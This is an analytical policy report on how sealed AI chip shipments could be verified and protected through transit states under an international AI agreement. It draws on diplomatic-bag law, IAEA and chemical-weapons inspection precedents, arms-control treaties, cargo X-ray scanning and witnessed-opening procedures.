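
Article 40 is the most obvious rule to copy, because it gives transit states the same duties as the receiving state. A chip agreement could impose such duties on its own parties, but it would bind a country such as Malaysia only if Malaysia accepted it. The commission's 1989 draft has a useful rule for emergencies. If illness or an accident, for example, prevents a courier from looking after a bag, the transit state must inform the sending state and keep the bag safe until the sending state's officials can collect it.

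The procedure for consular bags would suit chips better than absolute immunity. An officer with serious grounds for suspicion could ask to have the container opened. An international inspector would open it while the officer watched, then reseal it. If the verification body refused the request, the container would go back unopened. Continuity of knowledge could survive in both cases, as long as somebody trustworthy watched the container while it waited.

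Tunkin's objection would still apply, since a transit state could invent suspicions to block a shipment. But blocking a shipment mainly causes delay and expense, whereas opening it without a witness may permanently destroy evidence. A bigger drawback is that an officer who had caught real smugglers might have to return their chips. The procedure should therefore cover only shipments that the verification body confirms as its own.

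American couriers already do something similar. If local officials insist on opening or X-raying a pouch, the courier tries to phone the embassy for help. If that fails, the courier must abandon the stop and take the pouch on to the next one or back to where it came from.

The couriers' work is also a close practical precedent for moving AI servers. In 1984, Crawley writes, security officers found that electric typewriters at the American embassy in Moscow contained devices that recorded every keystroke. Couriers then began carrying equipment, which the government had bought and tested in the United States, to posts where staff might handle secrets. The aim was to prevent tampering, which a verification body would also want to do for AI servers.

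These couriers ride with the crew on freighters run by companies such as DHL, FedEx and UPS. A colleague on the ground watches until the cargo door closes, and another meets the aircraft when it lands. In 2018 the service did this with just over 100 couriers, so escorting chips by air looks feasible for at least some shipments. The verification body would need staff at every hub as well as on the aircraft.

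The commission also observed that a seal on a diplomatic bag keeps the contents confidential for the sender and gives the other state evidence against a false accusation of tampering. A transit state would have the same reason to respect a verification seal on a chip shipment. If chips went missing at the destination and the recipient blamed customs officers in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia could cite the intact seal as evidence that its officers had not opened the shipment.

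Only embassies should have sole control over the contents of what they send and an absolute ban on opening it, because they cannot let outsiders read their papers. International inspectors would already have seen what was in a chip shipment, so they could usually let a transit state's officers see it too, as long as one of the inspectors was present.

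## How have international inspectorates moved sealed equipment and materials across borders?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, sends cameras, radiation detectors and seals around the world and brings samples back to its laboratories. Chemical weapons inspectors also travel with their own instruments, and for decades American and Russian inspectors flew equipment into each other's countries. The treaties behind this work protect the inspectors' own belongings well but do much less for goods that belong to others and only carry an inspector's seal. AI chip shipments would normally fall into the second group.

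### What the IAEA can keep shut

The protection depends mostly on who holds the cargo:

| Cargo | Who holds it | Protection from a customs search |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, detectors, unused seals | The IAEA, or an airline on its behalf | Immunity, in states that accepted the IAEA's privileges agreement |
| Samples going to a laboratory | The IAEA, once an inspector takes custody | Probably the same immunity |
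| Nuclear material under an IAEA seal | A company or government | No immunity under that agreement |

The IAEA's *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959, INFCIRC/9) makes the agency's property immune from search, confiscation and "any other form of interference", wherever the property is and whoever is holding it. It also exempts the agency from customs duties, prohibitions and restrictions on articles it imports or exports for its official use. The customs exemption does not mention transit, but the ban on interference should protect a camera that is being transferred between planes.

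The agency may also send official communications in sealed bags, which have the same immunity as diplomatic bags. A state and the agency can agree on security precautions for the bags. Equipment is immune even when it is not in a bag.

A government that suspects abuse of a privilege has only a slow remedy, which is no help to a customs officer with a suspicious crate due to fly in two hours. The government must first consult the agency. If that fails and they cannot agree on another procedure, the question goes to the International Court of Justice, whose opinion both sides must accept. A state that wins may withhold the privilege, but not in a way that stops the agency from doing its main work.

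The INFCIRC/9 agreement binds only the IAEA members that have accepted it, which is about half of the membership, and a member may attach reservations when it accepts. Taiwan cannot join because it is not an IAEA member. Each accepting state must also be able to apply the agreement under its own law. Britain, for example, has the *International Atomic Energy Agency (Immunities and Privileges) Order 1974*, which includes an exemption from customs duties.

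States outside the IAEA's privileges agreement, INFCIRC/9, usually still owe the agency some immunities under their safeguards agreements, the treaties that let inspectors in. According to an IAEA brochure, 183 states have safeguards agreements in force. The IAEA's model text for them, INFCIRC/153, requires a state outside INFCIRC/9 to grant the immunities the agency needs to carry out its functions under that state's own agreement. But a camera that changes planes in one country on its way to a reactor in another arguably serves only the second country's agreement, so a transit state outside INFCIRC/9 might not have to grant any immunity for the camera.

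Most samples are small. An inspector collects an environmental sample by wiping a cloth across a surface, according to Wagman's *Life cycle of a sample*. The same IAEA brochure gives figures of 481 environmental samples and 487 samples of nuclear material. Under INFCIRC/153, the agency and the state arrange how to ship them. If customs officers spoiled a sample, an inspector could often go back for another.

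Immunity from search also does not oblige anyone to carry a parcel. Airlines and ports sometimes refuse radioactive cargo that complies with every safety rule, and the IAEA (2024) reports that these denials and delays continue. An international committee on the problem met eight times before it ended in 2013, according to World Nuclear News' *Human cost stressed as action planned to tackle delay and denial*, and a new working group was set up for 2023 to 2026. Carriers accept servers much more readily than plutonium, but they might become less willing if a transit state could fine them for paperwork mistakes.

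Sealed nuclear material is the closest match to sealed AI chips, and it gets the least protection. The uranium belongs to a company or a government, and an IAEA seal on the drum does not give the agency custody of it. The agency owns the seal, so it could argue that an officer who cuts it is interfering with agency property. But it would be odd if a seal worth a few dollars could make several tonnes of someone else's uranium immune from search.

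### A sealed shipment of uranium

Suppose that a plant in Kazakhstan sells two tonnes of uranium, enriched to 5 percent, to a fuel factory in South Korea. The transfer rules in INFCIRC/153 apply above one "effective kilogram", a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. For enriched uranium, the formula multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment:

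2,000 kg × 0.05² = 5 effective kilograms

The shipment is therefore well over the threshold, and it proceeds as follows:

1. After signing the contract, Kazakhstan notifies the IAEA, normally at least two weeks before workers prepare the uranium for shipping. The notice gives the destination, the approximate dates and, if possible, the expected quantity and composition. It also says when South Korea will take over responsibility.
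2. Inspectors may come to identify and measure the uranium, on as little as 24 hours' notice. They can seal the packages if the agency wants to or Kazakhstan asks them to.
3. Kazakhstan remains responsible until the agreed handover. The two governments might choose the moment when a ship is loaded, for example, but the handover cannot be later than arrival at the destination.
4. If an unusual incident suggests that uranium may be missing, a special report must go to the IAEA. A significant delay counts as such an incident.
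5. South Korea tells the IAEA when it expects the uranium and when it plans to unpack it. Inspectors can attend the unpacking and measure the contents again.

The two weeks' notice is similar to the 14 days in Scher and colleagues' draft AI agreement, but the IAEA has no veto, unlike the draft's verification body. The IAEA is not allowed to delay the dispatch or the unpacking, even if its inspectors are late.

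Kazakhstan's notice also does not have to name the countries on the route. Under INFCIRC/153, a country does not become responsible for nuclear material merely because the material crosses its territory, and transit states have no duty to respect the seal or report an opening. The 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material does require its parties to guard such material while it is on their territory, and it provides for advance warning to states whose land, ports or airports the shipment will use. These rules are meant to prevent theft and do not stop customs officers from breaking the seal.

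Nuclear safeguards can tolerate transit states' freedom to open sealed containers because inspectors do not rely on the seal alone. INFCIRC/153 treats accounting for the material as the fundamental safeguard, and it uses containment and surveillance, which include seals, as complementary measures. If officers in a transit state open a drum of uranium on its way from Kazakhstan to South Korea, inspectors can weigh and analyse the uranium when it arrives. If the results match those from Kazakhstan, it matters little who looked inside. An AI agreement that copied these rules would also leave transit states free to open containers, but inspectors would not have an equally good way to check the contents afterwards.

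### When governments get in the way

Public cases of customs officers opening or seizing IAEA equipment in transit are hard to find. Such incidents may be rare, or the agency may settle them quietly. Its yearly report on how states carry out safeguards is confidential, and outsiders learn about it mainly from leaks. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) described an edition in which several states had delayed inspectors' access to a site or limited their activities, but these problems occurred at the site, not at the border.

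A dispute in Iran shows how a government can insist on examining equipment despite the IAEA's immunities. In June 2021 an attack damaged a workshop for centrifuge parts at Karaj, along with the agency's cameras there. Iranian officials suspected that the attackers had hacked the cameras, an idea the agency's head dismissed as absurd. For months, Iran refused to let the agency install new ones. Because the agency could not install cameras without Iran's consent, it agreed in December to provide a sample camera, which Iranian security officials could examine in the presence of inspectors. Iran then allowed the installation.

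In spring 2008 Azerbaijani customs officers also held up a Russian consignment for Iran's nuclear power station at Bushehr, a project under IAEA safeguards, and released it after several weeks. IRNA's *Halting Russian nuclear parcel's export to Iran a customs issue* (2008) quotes Iran's ambassador, who insisted that the export was legal and blamed the delay on technical and customs-clearance reasons. The IAEA's immunities did not apply because the equipment was a supplier's. Commercial chips on their way to a monitored data centre would be in much the same position.

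Transit countries also featured in the collapse of inspections under New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia. In August 2022 Russia announced that it would temporarily bar American inspectors. Its foreign ministry complained that American allies had closed their airspace to aircraft carrying Russian inspectors, and that transit countries had made visas harder to get (WorldECR, 2022). The ministry had raised the airspace closures with the governments concerned and received no answer. The United States wanted inspections to resume, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections* (2022).

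Russia may have used flight and visa restrictions as an excuse to suspend inspections. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Russia's Suspension of Nuclear Weapons Inspections Is Latest Blow to Arms Control* points out that governments can make exceptions to such restrictions, and finds it more plausible that Russia acted because the United States had just given notice of an imminent inspection. Even so, Russia's complaint drew on a real weakness in New START. The treaty bound only the United States and Russia, but inspectors' aircraft had to cross the airspace of countries that had no obligations under it. Inspections never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

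### Tape measures and sun hats

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 parties, binds transit states. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* makes samples and approved equipment inviolable while inspectors carry them, both in the country being inspected and in any other party they pass through. If inspectors have to cross another party's territory to reach a site, that party must also facilitate the journey.

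The inspected country may still check the equipment at the point of entry, with the inspectors present. It can confirm that each item matches its approved description and carries the right authentication, and exclude any item that does not. The annex gives no such right to a transit state, which must let the equipment through. This seems sensible, since the destination has to worry about what the instruments will record.

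Governments can accept this partly because they know in advance what is in the cases. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, keeps an equipment list that its member states approve. OPCW's *List of Approved Inspection Equipment with Operational Requirements and Technical Specifications* (2010) includes X-ray equipment, fibre-optic seals, duct tape and sun hats. A later OPCW list (2016) gives the manufacturer and model number of even a three-metre tape measure.

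Each member state also has the right to study every item well before inspectors use it on its territory, and may refuse any item it had no chance to study. Where applicable, the equipment should have locks, seals or other protection against tampering. Analytical instruments must be able to suppress information unrelated to the inspection, and the inspected country must be able to verify this at the point of entry.

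The right to study equipment in advance would be useful for AI chips. If a transit state's engineers could take apart a specimen server, its customs officers would have less reason to open a sealed server of the same model, though they would still have to trust that the two matched. Iran's examination of a sample camera worked in much the same way.

The convention's rules on samples offer some protection even if somebody tampers with a package. The inspected country can keep part of each sample or take a duplicate, and when inspectors send samples abroad, at least two laboratories must analyse them. If a sample changed on the way, comparing it with the retained part or duplicate should reveal the change. A chip manufacturer could hold back one server from each batch as a reference, but technicians would have to compare each delivered server with it.

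The Chemical Weapons Convention's guarantee of inviolability is harder to extend to chips because it covers only equipment that inspectors carry with them. The OPCW also keeps approved equipment in its custody and uses it only for its own inspections, so a transit state gives up much less by leaving that equipment alone than it would by leaving commercial servers alone.

### Two seals on every crate

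In the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open and reseal each other's equipment. American monitors needed a lot of equipment to watch the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia. The US State Department's *Procedures for Delivering and Examining Equipment and Supplies Transported by Inspection Airplanes* describes how such cargo reached a monitored site.

The inspecting country sent an inventory through its embassy at least ten days before the aircraft landed. The inventory gave the weight and dimensions of each large item and described the contents of each container so that officials could match them to an agreed list. The host country then chose to examine the cargo at the point of entry, at an airport near the site or at the site itself. Until both countries had signed a joint inventory, the cargo stayed in storage that nobody could enter without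 representatives of both.

If the examination took place before the cargo reached the site, the inspecting country repacked it and both countries sealed it. On arrival, the two countries examined the seals together, and the monitors opened each container in front of their escorts. The monitors could also watch the cargo wherever workers moved it from one vehicle to another.

The host country could impound any item it thought could do something unrelated to monitoring. The monitors could then explain the item's purpose. If the host was not persuaded, both sides wrote down their views and kept a copy. The item stayed in storage that neither side could enter alone until the host changed its mind or the item left the country.

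New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* kept part of this system. The host could provide containers at the point of entry for storing inspectors' equipment, secured with the inspecting country's locks and seals. Again, the containers could be accessed only with representatives of both countries present.

This procedure would suit AI chips better than immunity in one important respect, because officials can look inside the container without interrupting continuity of knowledge. A representative of the other side watches the container from when it is opened until both seals are on. If the verification body had an inspector at a transit airport, the inspector could do the same there, and opening the container for twenty minutes would do little harm.

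But START, like the rules on diplomatic bags, relied on reciprocity, since each country had monitors on the other's territory. Checking a server against a packing list also wouldn't reveal altered firmware. And the inventory, like Malaysia's permit form, would show the transit state in advance which crates to look for.

### Syria's chemicals at Gioia Tauro

In 2014 an international operation took Syria's chemical weapons materials through a commercial transshipment port. Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention after an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, and it declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. The country was at war, so the plan was to destroy most of them abroad.

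The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its parties to transfer chemical weapons to anyone, so governments needed special permission to help remove Syria's. UN Security Council Resolution 2118, adopted on 27 September 2013, authorised states to acquire, transport, transfer and destroy the weapons. Finding a place to destroy them was harder. Albania turned down an American request to host the work in November after street protests. The United States instead fitted a cargo ship, the *Cape Ray*, with two units to neutralise the most dangerous chemicals at sea.

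Syrian forces drove the chemicals to the port of Latakia, where a joint OPCW-UN mission verified them before loading. The first load left on 7 January 2014 aboard the Danish ship *Ark Futura*. The Norwegian ship *Taiko* carried other loads. Danish, Norwegian and British warships escorted both vessels, and Russia and China also provided naval protection. The OPCW's plan had called for the most dangerous chemicals to leave by the end of 2013 and most of the rest by 5 February 2014, but the last load did not leave until 23 June.

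The *Ark Futura* then had to transfer its most dangerous cargo to the *Cape Ray*. In January the Italian government had offered Gioia Tauro, a large container transshipment port in Calabria, for the transfer. Local mayors complained that nobody had consulted them, and the government assured residents that the containers would go from ship to ship without storage on land.

On 2 July port workers transferred 78 containers, holding about 600 tonnes of chemicals, in less than 12 hours. The *Cape Ray* sailed the same day for international waters, where its crew finished neutralising 581 tonnes of a sarin ingredient and about 20 tonnes of mustard agent on 18 August. Other chemicals went directly to plants in Finland, Britain and the United States.

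The operation needed consent from the Security Council, the OPCW's executive council (which approved the destruction plan), Syria and the governments that lent ships. Ministers in Italy, the transit state, had agreed to the transfer almost six months before the *Ark Futura* docked, so the containers' passage did not depend on a customs officer's decision at the port.

A few very large chip shipments could perhaps travel this way, for example if a country left an AI agreement and had to send its clusters abroad. The 78 containers would have carried about 45,000 chips if each had held eight 72-chip racks. But governments would not arrange warships and a cabinet decision for a factory's weekly deliveries.

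Everyone along the route wanted to be rid of Syria's chemicals as soon as possible, whereas a transit state might want to keep some AI chips or study them. Inspectors could also verify only what Syria had declared, and the OPCW later found that the declaration was incomplete.

### Thousands of shipments with private owners

The main obstacle would be getting inspectors to the seals, rather than the number of seals. The IAEA verified about 27,900 seals in 2021, with a core group of about 275 inspectors. If a million AI chips a year crossed borders in racks of 72, one seal per rack would require roughly 14,000 seals. In eight-chip servers, the same chips would fill 125,000 boxes, although several boxes could share a pallet and a seal. But the IAEA's seals are mostly at nuclear facilities that its inspectors visit anyway, while seals on chips would pass through cargo terminals where the verification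 body might have no staff.

The Chemical Weapons Convention in effect requires escorts, but the verification body could provide them for only a limited number of shipments. If two inspectors accompany each shipment, a trip takes three days including the return, and an inspector can travel 200 days a year, then 500 shipments a year would need 15 inspectors. Ten thousand would need 300, which is more than the IAEA's core group. The verification body could therefore escort large consignments but would want to rely on seals alone for small ones.

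Private ownership of the chips is a more awkward problem, because the strongest immunities cover an inspectorate's own property. A possible solution is in INFCIRC/9, which extends the IAEA's immunity to property in its *custody*, as long as the agency holds the property to carry out its official functions. An AI agreement could use the same wording and have the verification body take custody of the chips during the journey. The company would still own them, but a transit state that had accepted the rule could not search them.

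No one appears to have used the custody rule for commercial freight on this scale, and doing so would create liability problems. If a rack disappeared, its owner would presumably expect the verification body to pay for it, but that body would be immune from lawsuits unless it waived its immunity. INFCIRC/9 requires the IAEA to provide another way to settle private disputes, and the verification body would need the same, along with substantial insurance.

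Customs services would also object to duty-free treatment of commercial chips. Under INFCIRC/9, the IAEA may sell goods it imported duty-free only on conditions that the country's government agrees to. Chips for a commercial data centre would need different tax rules to stop companies from using the verification body's immunity to avoid import duty. States granted the IAEA this immunity for cameras and samples, and might well refuse it for commercial servers that had only temporarily changed custody.

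## Can customs officers be satisfied without destroying the seal's evidence?

An officer looking at a sealed crate of AI servers in a transit warehouse wants to know whether the cargo matches its declaration, whether it is safe to put on an aircraft, and whether anything else is inside. Customs services usually try cheaper checks before opening a crate. *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (Rogers, Jaccard et al., 2016) describes the usual order: officers select some containers, scan those, and open the ones whose scans look suspicious. Opening is slow and expensive, and officers have to document it carefully in case the goods turn out to be legitimate and the owner wants compensation.

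| What the officer wants to know | Checks that leave the seal alone | What might still justify opening |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the declared shipment? | Shipping records, confirmation from the verification body, reading the seal | A number that does not match, or a damaged seal |
| Is the quantity right? | Weighing, X-ray | An unexplained difference in weight |
| Is it safe to fly? | Radiation detection, X-ray, sniffer dogs | An alarm, or an image too dark to read |
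| Is anything else inside? | X-ray, compared with an image of the same model | An object that does not belong there |

### Records, seals and scales

Paperwork is the least intrusive thing to check and the easiest to fake. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest comparing export licences with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill and warehouse logs. They rate the effectiveness of these checks as low because smugglers can forge documents.

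With a treaty shipment, the officer could also send the consignment and seal numbers to the verification body and get a signed reply within minutes. The reply would confirm that the body approved the shipment and list what its inspectors saw at dispatch. A smuggler could still copy a genuine number onto another crate, so the officer would have to compare the seal with a photograph of the original.

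The chips themselves are no help at this stage because they are switched off. Avellar and Grunewald describe a way to check a chip's location by timing its replies to servers in known places, but the method works only once the chip is running in a data centre.

Weighing a shipment is quick and would catch extra servers. The 1989 U.S.-Soviet *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which settled the details of inspections under the INF missile treaty, allowed weights to differ from the declared figure by up to 3 percent. A shipment of 30 eight-chip H100 servers weighs about 3,900 kg, so the same tolerance would be 117 kg, slightly less than the weight of one server. Weighing would therefore reveal five undeclared servers and might reveal one, but it would miss a swapped chip or a small parcel of drugs.

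Radiation detectors are also quick, but they can miss material that a smuggler has shielded, as well as highly enriched uranium, which emits little radiation to begin with (Henderson 2019, *Analysis of the Frequency and Detectability of Objects Resembling Nuclear/Radiological Threats*). Heavy shielding shows up on an X-ray as a dense lump, so each method catches some of what the other misses. Using 122,500 scans of ordinary containers, Henderson found that looking for such lumps would raise a false alarm in about 2 percent of scans or fewer. The rate could well be higher for server racks, which are full of dense metal.

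### What can an X-ray show in a server rack?

There seems to be no published test of a cargo scanner on server racks, so any estimate has to be inferred from other cargo. A GB200 NVL72 rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes and takes up about 1.4 cubic metres, so it is roughly as dense as water. An X-ray crossing its 60 cm width would pass through as much material as there is in 7 cm of steel. The scanner that produced Henderson's images can penetrate 31 cm of steel, according to its manufacturer, so a single rack should be well within its range.

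A full container is harder to X-ray. *X-Radiography of Cargo Containers* (2007) considers a container with 78 grams of material per square centimetre in the beam's path. Two racks end to end across a container would come to about 210 grams per square centimetre, equivalent to 26 cm of steel, and parts such as heat sinks and power supplies are denser than average. Officers would get a much better image by taking the racks out and scanning them one at a time.

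Each pixel in Henderson's images covers about 5 by 5 mm. At that resolution, an officer could probably count the servers in a crate and notice a missing tray or a large object in a space that should be empty. Individual chips would be harder to see because they lie flat in the trays, so a horizontal beam meets them edge-on, where they are only a few millimetres thick. The images probably wouldn't show a swapped chip or a small added component, and they certainly wouldn't show altered firmware.

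Drugs could also be hard to spot. Rogers and colleagues note that cargo images are cluttered, and that the high energies needed to get through a container make materials harder to tell apart. X-rays are particularly bad at distinguishing one organic material from another, according to *Review of current and emerging technologies which use ionising radiation* (2011), by the British defence laboratory Dstl. Drug-laced vape cartridges like those Malaysian officers found in processor casings might therefore pass for plastic parts.

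Better scanners may eventually help. *Computed Tomography imaging of large cargos* (2018) simulates a three-dimensional scan with 2 mm pixels. *Muon Imaging for Illicit Cargo Detection* (2025) simulates scanning with muons, naturally occurring particles from cosmic rays that can pass through thick cargo. In the simulation, a one-minute exposure could reveal hidden cocaine, and a longer second scan could locate it. The researchers hope to shorten the second scan to 10 or 15 minutes.

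A cheaper improvement would be to give officers a reference image of each server model, so that they only have to look for differences. INF inspectors did something similar with radiation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* recounts that an American team measured the radiation from two types of Soviet missile in their canisters in 1989, and Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. Later teams compared their measurements with that benchmark. Reference images of servers would be less exact, because scanners differ between airports.

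### Would scanning damage the chips?

Almost certainly not. Dstl found that a cargo scan typically delivers about 10 micrograys (the gray is the unit of absorbed radiation), and the highest figure it found was 115. Bernard and Blish, in *Considerations for Minimizing Radiation Doses to Components during X-ray Inspection*, give approximate thresholds at which errors start to become more likely:

| Component | Threshold (grays) |
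|---|---|
| Flash memory | 50–150 |
| DRAM (working memory) | 150–500 |
| Microprocessors | 150–700 |

Doses add up over repeated scans, but even at 115 micrograys each, it would take more than 400,000 scans to reach the lowest of these figures.

Other figures leave a smaller safety margin. *Material Decomposed Cargo Imaging with Dual Energy Megavoltage Radiography* (2017) calculates a dose of 875 micrograys for a scan at two energies, and cites a limit of 5,000 micrograys for cargo scanning. Some denser flash memory has shown errors at only 0.5 grays, the dose from 100 scans at that limit. Low-energy X-rays cause most of the damage, and *Effects of X-ray Exposure on NOR and NAND Flash Memories* reports that thin copper or aluminium foil is enough to prevent it. A server's metal case should give similar protection.

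Bernard worked for a company that makes X-ray equipment, and Blish worked for the chipmaker AMD. Their thresholds predate today's AI chips. A manufacturer could find out whether scanning damages these chips by scanning one server a few hundred times and then testing it.

### Would scanning reveal a secret design?

A cargo scanner could not reveal a chip's circuits. Bernard and Blish describe laboratory X-ray machines that show the fine wires inside a chip's package, but technicians get this detail by placing the chip within millimetres of the X-ray source. A cargo scan could still show the layout of a rack, its cooling, and the size and position of any monitoring device. Governments that already disagree about X-raying diplomatic bags may also disagree about scanning sealed chip shipments.

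In March 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how to inspect railcars leaving the missile factory in Votkinsk. American inspectors wanted to use CargoScan, a giant X-ray machine, to check that the railcars did not contain banned SS-20 missiles. Soviet officials worried that the machine might reveal design details and affect the missiles' solid fuel, as the former inspector Justin Lifflander recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015).

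On 1 March a railcar came out before the two sides had agreed that CargoScan was ready. They moved it into a building in the American compound and watched it together for more than a week while diplomats argued. On 9 March the Americans asked to see inside the canister, which the treaty allowed as an alternative. Soviet staff took off the lid, and inspectors with flashlights saw what appeared to be a permitted SS-25. The railcar left unscanned, as did two more that day, according to an official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Experts from both countries spent five days at the site working out new procedures, and scanning began before the end of the month.

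Both sides maintained continuity of knowledge throughout the dispute because neither left the railcar unattended. But the delay exposed the factory to late-delivery fines, which the Soviets put at $27,000. A delayed chip shipment would tie up much more money, so governments should agree on scanning procedures before the first shipment.

A rule for imaging machines in the 1989 memorandum could also apply to customs scanners. Any imaging machine the Soviets installed at the American site in Magna, Utah, had to be designed so that it could not image parts of a missile that the two countries had excluded, and the Soviets had to explain how it stored its data. A transit state might refuse to modify its own scanners, though, and covering a monitoring device with lead would make it look suspicious. The simplest solution may be to design the device so that its outline reveals nothing important.

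The verification body would also want to know whether a shipment had been scanned. *X-Ray Scan Detection for Cargo Integrity* (2011) describes a battery-powered prototype from an American national laboratory that detects a cargo scan, records the time and can send an alert. Customs would need to know about the device in advance, since an unexplained battery and radio in a crate could easily look like a bomb.

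### An inner seal that customs leaves alone

If officers still want to open the container, packing the shipment in two layers could let them do so without breaking the verification seal. Inspectors would lock each rack or crate in an inner enclosure and put the verification seal on that. The outer container would carry an ordinary customs seal, which officers could break whenever local law allowed. They could then count the enclosures, check each seal, search the packing material, and weigh and scan the enclosures one at a time.

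If the inner seals arrive intact, inspectors have good evidence that nobody removed, swapped or altered a chip, or photographed the inside of a server. If one is broken, they can quarantine that enclosure and release the rest.

The officer still has not seen inside the enclosures, so he has to trust the inspectors who watched the packing or rely on his scanner. The law of most transit states would also let him open an enclosure as he opened the outer container, so the arrangement depends on his government agreeing to leave the enclosures closed.

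The inner seals also cannot reveal tampering in the space around them, such as the packaging where American authorities hid trackers. Some of the trackers were the size of a smartphone, according to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025). The Citizen's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* adds that people in the supply chain did not know who had installed them or where along the route. Inspectors at the destination could remove these trackers by throwing away the outer packaging, but an inner seal would have to keep trackers out of the servers, or at least show that someone had been inside.

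It is uncertain whether a seal would reveal tampering, since the Argonne team defeated every seal it tested. Commercial ratings offer little reassurance, because many measure strength, and inspectors care more about whether a seal shows tampering than how hard it is to break. British customs, for example, sorts some seals by whether they withstand a force of 1,000 kg or 250 kg.

Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 described American intelligence staff intercepting network equipment on its way to customers, modifying it and sending it on. A verification body should therefore assume that a capable state might get past a single seal. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, recommends combining imperfect tools so that each makes up for another's weaknesses. For an enclosure, this could mean two seals of different designs, a sensor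 inside, and laboratory examination of some seals after use.

### How would a witnessed opening work?

Some enclosures will have to be opened anyway, perhaps because a scan is unclear or the officer has a tip. International transport regulations for radioactive packages offer a precedent. They let customs inspect the contents only with qualified people present, and require an opened package to be restored to its original condition before it travels on.

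For AI chips, a witnessed opening could go like this:

1. Customs notifies the verification body, gives a reason and names the enclosures it wants to open. Until a witness arrives, they stay in a room with two locks, one controlled by customs and one by the verification body or its local agent.
2. The verification officer arrives, and customs checks his credentials against a list it already holds. This is a sensible precaution on both sides. According to a 2026 American indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, one of the accused smugglers posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.
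3. They set up at least two cameras, each in view of the other, so that nobody can interfere with one unseen. Recording starts before anyone touches a seal.
4. The two officers examine the seal together. The verification officer then breaks it and opens the enclosure. Nobody connects a cable or a storage device to the servers.
5. They count the servers and compare the serial numbers with the dispatch list.
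6. The verification officer repacks the servers and both officers apply new seals, as under START.
7. Both sign a record of the times, the people present, the enclosures opened, the old and new seal numbers, and anything that did not match. If they disagree, each writes down his own view. Each side keeps a copy of the film.

The verification officer should then stay until the cargo is on the aircraft.

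The serial-number check does not reliably identify the hardware. The same indictment alleges that smugglers put manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers on dummy servers to fool inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald suggest confirming a chip's identity with its built-in cryptographic key, but someone has to switch the chip on first, so that check would normally happen at the destination.

Customs would not have to open everything. Suppose that 5 of 30 enclosures contain contraband and the officer picks three at random. The chance that all three are clean is

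25/30 × 24/29 × 23/28 ≈ 0.57

so he has a 43 percent chance of finding something. If he opens six, the chance rises to about 70 percent. If only one enclosure contains contraband, opening three gives him just a 10 percent chance, so sampling is better at deterring large-scale smuggling than at finding a single parcel.

Without a witness, officers would open the enclosure themselves, fit a customs seal and perhaps record its number, as TIR requires. The two procedures leave inspectors at the destination with quite different evidence:

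| Question | Witnessed opening | Unwitnessed opening and customs reseal |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone remove chips? | The witness counted them before resealing | Inspectors must recount on arrival |
| Did anyone swap chips? | The film and the witness make this unlikely | Inspectors must test each chip's identity |
| Did anyone alter the firmware or add a part? | Unlikely, if the witness saw everything | Technicians must examine the servers, perhaps without a clear answer |
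| Did anyone see confidential parts? | Yes, but the witness knows what they saw | Unknown |
| Who caused any damage? | The signed record should show this | Each side can blame the other |

This works only if the witness is honest and alert. Two inspectors would be better than one, because a single inspector can be bribed, threatened or distracted.

### How long would it take, and who would do it?

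Suppose that officers open a consignment of 30 servers, spend five minutes on each, and need another hour to set up the cameras, reseal everything and sign the record. The opening would take about three and a half hours. Most of the delay would come from waiting for the witnesses and then for another flight. The figures below are rough assumptions:

| | Major hub | Remote airport |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for inspectors | 1–2 hours | 24–36 hours |
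| Opening and resealing | 3.5 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Waiting for another flight | 6–24 hours | 1–3 days |
| Total | About 10–30 hours | About 2–5 days |

Keeping two inspectors on call every day of the year takes 730 person-days, so a hub would need four people if each works 200 days a year. Keeping two on duty at the airport around the clock in eight-hour shifts would take 11. The American operation at Votkinsk was larger, with about 30 inspectors working 12-hour shifts to watch a single factory, but they also had to patrol its perimeter.

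Remote airports could share a regional team of four inspectors. If customs officers there opened 20 shipments a year, and each trip took two of the inspectors four days, the team would spend 160 person-days on openings, less than one inspector's working year. Most of the cost would come from keeping inspectors available, so it would make sense to route shipments through a few hubs and give the inspectors other work between openings.

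At a remote airport, using a witness on a video link could save a day or more. Avellar and Grunewald recommend cameras that can prove their identity cryptographically, and unpredictable instructions during the call, such as asking someone to hold up a code, to guard against AI-generated video. A video witness would still be a weaker safeguard than one in person, because the transit state controls the room and everyone in it. If the only problem is that the airport has no scanner, the officer may be able to borrow one. Port Technology's *Throughput performance factors in X-ray cargo screening systems* says that a mobile scanner can be ready within about 30 minutes of arriving. Otherwise, customs could send the shipment on unopened to a hub where inspectors are waiting, unless the officer doubts that it is safe to fly.

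## What would a treaty have to say to preserve custody across borders?

A witnessed opening works only if the transit state admits the witness and waits for them to arrive before opening the shipment. A treaty can require this only of the countries that join it, so a sender has to know which countries on the route are parties before relying on any clause.

### Countries outside the agreement

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a non-party without its consent. Article 35 adds that a non-party takes on an obligation only if it "expressly accepts that obligation in writing". Rights are easier to grant because the convention presumes consent to them. An AI agreement could therefore promise advance notice to every transit state, but it could not require a non-party to leave a crate unopened.

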